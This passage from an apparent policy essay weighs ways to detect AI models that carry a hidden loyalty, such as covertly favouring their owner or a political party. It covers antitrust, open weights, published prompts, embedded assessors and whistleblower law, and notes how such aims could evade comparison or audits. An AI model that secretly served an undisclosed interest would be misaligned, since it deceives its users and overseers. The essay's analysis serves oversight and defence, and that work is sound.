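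### Competition and antitrust

Competition works best against a bias that people can see, since customers have no reason to leave over an aim they have not noticed.

Having several suppliers can still help people detect bias or a hidden aim in a model. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider. An official who asked three models to review a draft law might notice that only one recommended an exemption for the company that owned it. This method fails if the models share a bias, as most leading models do on American political questions, or if the hidden aim appears only in rare situations that nobody thinks to compare.

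Antitrust law can preserve the competition that this depends on, for example by blocking mergers or exclusive deals. In September 2025 the judge in the US government's search case against Google barred the company from making exclusive distribution contracts for products including its Gemini app. But the government had filed that case in 2020, and AI can change a great deal in a few years. Antitrust investigators can demand internal documents, which might happen to reveal a hidden aim, but secretly favouring a party is not in itself an antitrust offence. Officials can also use the threat of a case to pressure a company, as Justice Alito suggested when he wrote about the White House and Facebook.

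### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights removes some of its developer's power. The developer can't switch off a copy that runs on someone else's computers, or secretly change its instructions. Researchers can examine the model's internal workings and retrain it if they dislike its politics.

Open weights protect people better against losing access to AI than against a loyalty hidden inside it. The weights are a vast list of numbers, so people could not read a hidden aim in them as they could in a system prompt. Everyone who downloaded the model would get the aim too, just as people who download DeepSeek's models get their favourable opinions of China's leaders. The training data may be the best place to look for such an aim, but companies that publish weights often keep that data private. Open weights also spread dangerous abilities, and a developer can't take the weights back after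 publishing them.

### Published prompts and model rules

Publishing a system prompt can quickly expose crude attempts to steer a model, as happened with the line in Grok's prompt that protected Musk and Trump. But readers have to trust that the published prompt is complete, and xAI's published prompt history left out one of the lines behind Grok's antisemitic posts. Even a complete prompt doesn't show what the company trained into the model.

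Published rules for a model's behaviour also give people a basis for holding the company to its promises. If a company promises that its model will not favour the company's owner, customers, employees and courts can treat an instruction to favour him as a breach. The rules do not reveal such an instruction, so someone still needs to find it.

### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026 two leading AI developers began letting outsiders work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently,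 though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Assessors with access to training data and internal messages would have a much better chance of finding a hidden political aim than people who can only question the finished model. Whether they found one would depend on what they were allowed to examine and whether they looked for it. METR is best known for measuring what AI systems can do, which requires different skills from tracing whose interests a system serves. A few assessors also cannot read everything in a large company, and an owner who planned the deception could hide it from them.

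Anthropic compared its assessors to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. The AI companies chose their assessors and agreed to the terms voluntarily. Making access compulsory would fix this weakness, but it would also give officials more power over the companies, and the Anthropic dispute shows how they might use it against one they consider politically hostile. Legislators could reduce that risk by requiring access but giving the choice of assessors to a body that neither the company nor the president controls.

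### Whistleblowers

Someone who helped plant a hidden aim could tell auditors whose interests to ask about and which training data to search. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, a name alone was usually not enough, so documents or data would be far more useful.

Employees who report that a model has been secretly slanted have uneven legal protection. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects certain employees of leading AI developers who report a catastrophic risk, defined as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of specified kinds. A model that quietly favoured its owner or a political party probably would not meet that definition. Other laws protect employees who report crimes or fraud, but an engineer may not know whether secretly slanting a model counts as either.

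A better law would protect anyone who reported a concealed instruction or training method that made a model serve an undisclosed interest, whichever party benefited. It would need to let people report to more than one body, because the official who receives a report may be the person the model serves. Such protection is most useful while companies still need many people to build their models, because once a chief executive can tell an AI system to prepare the data and run the training, there may be no engineer left to report the concealment.
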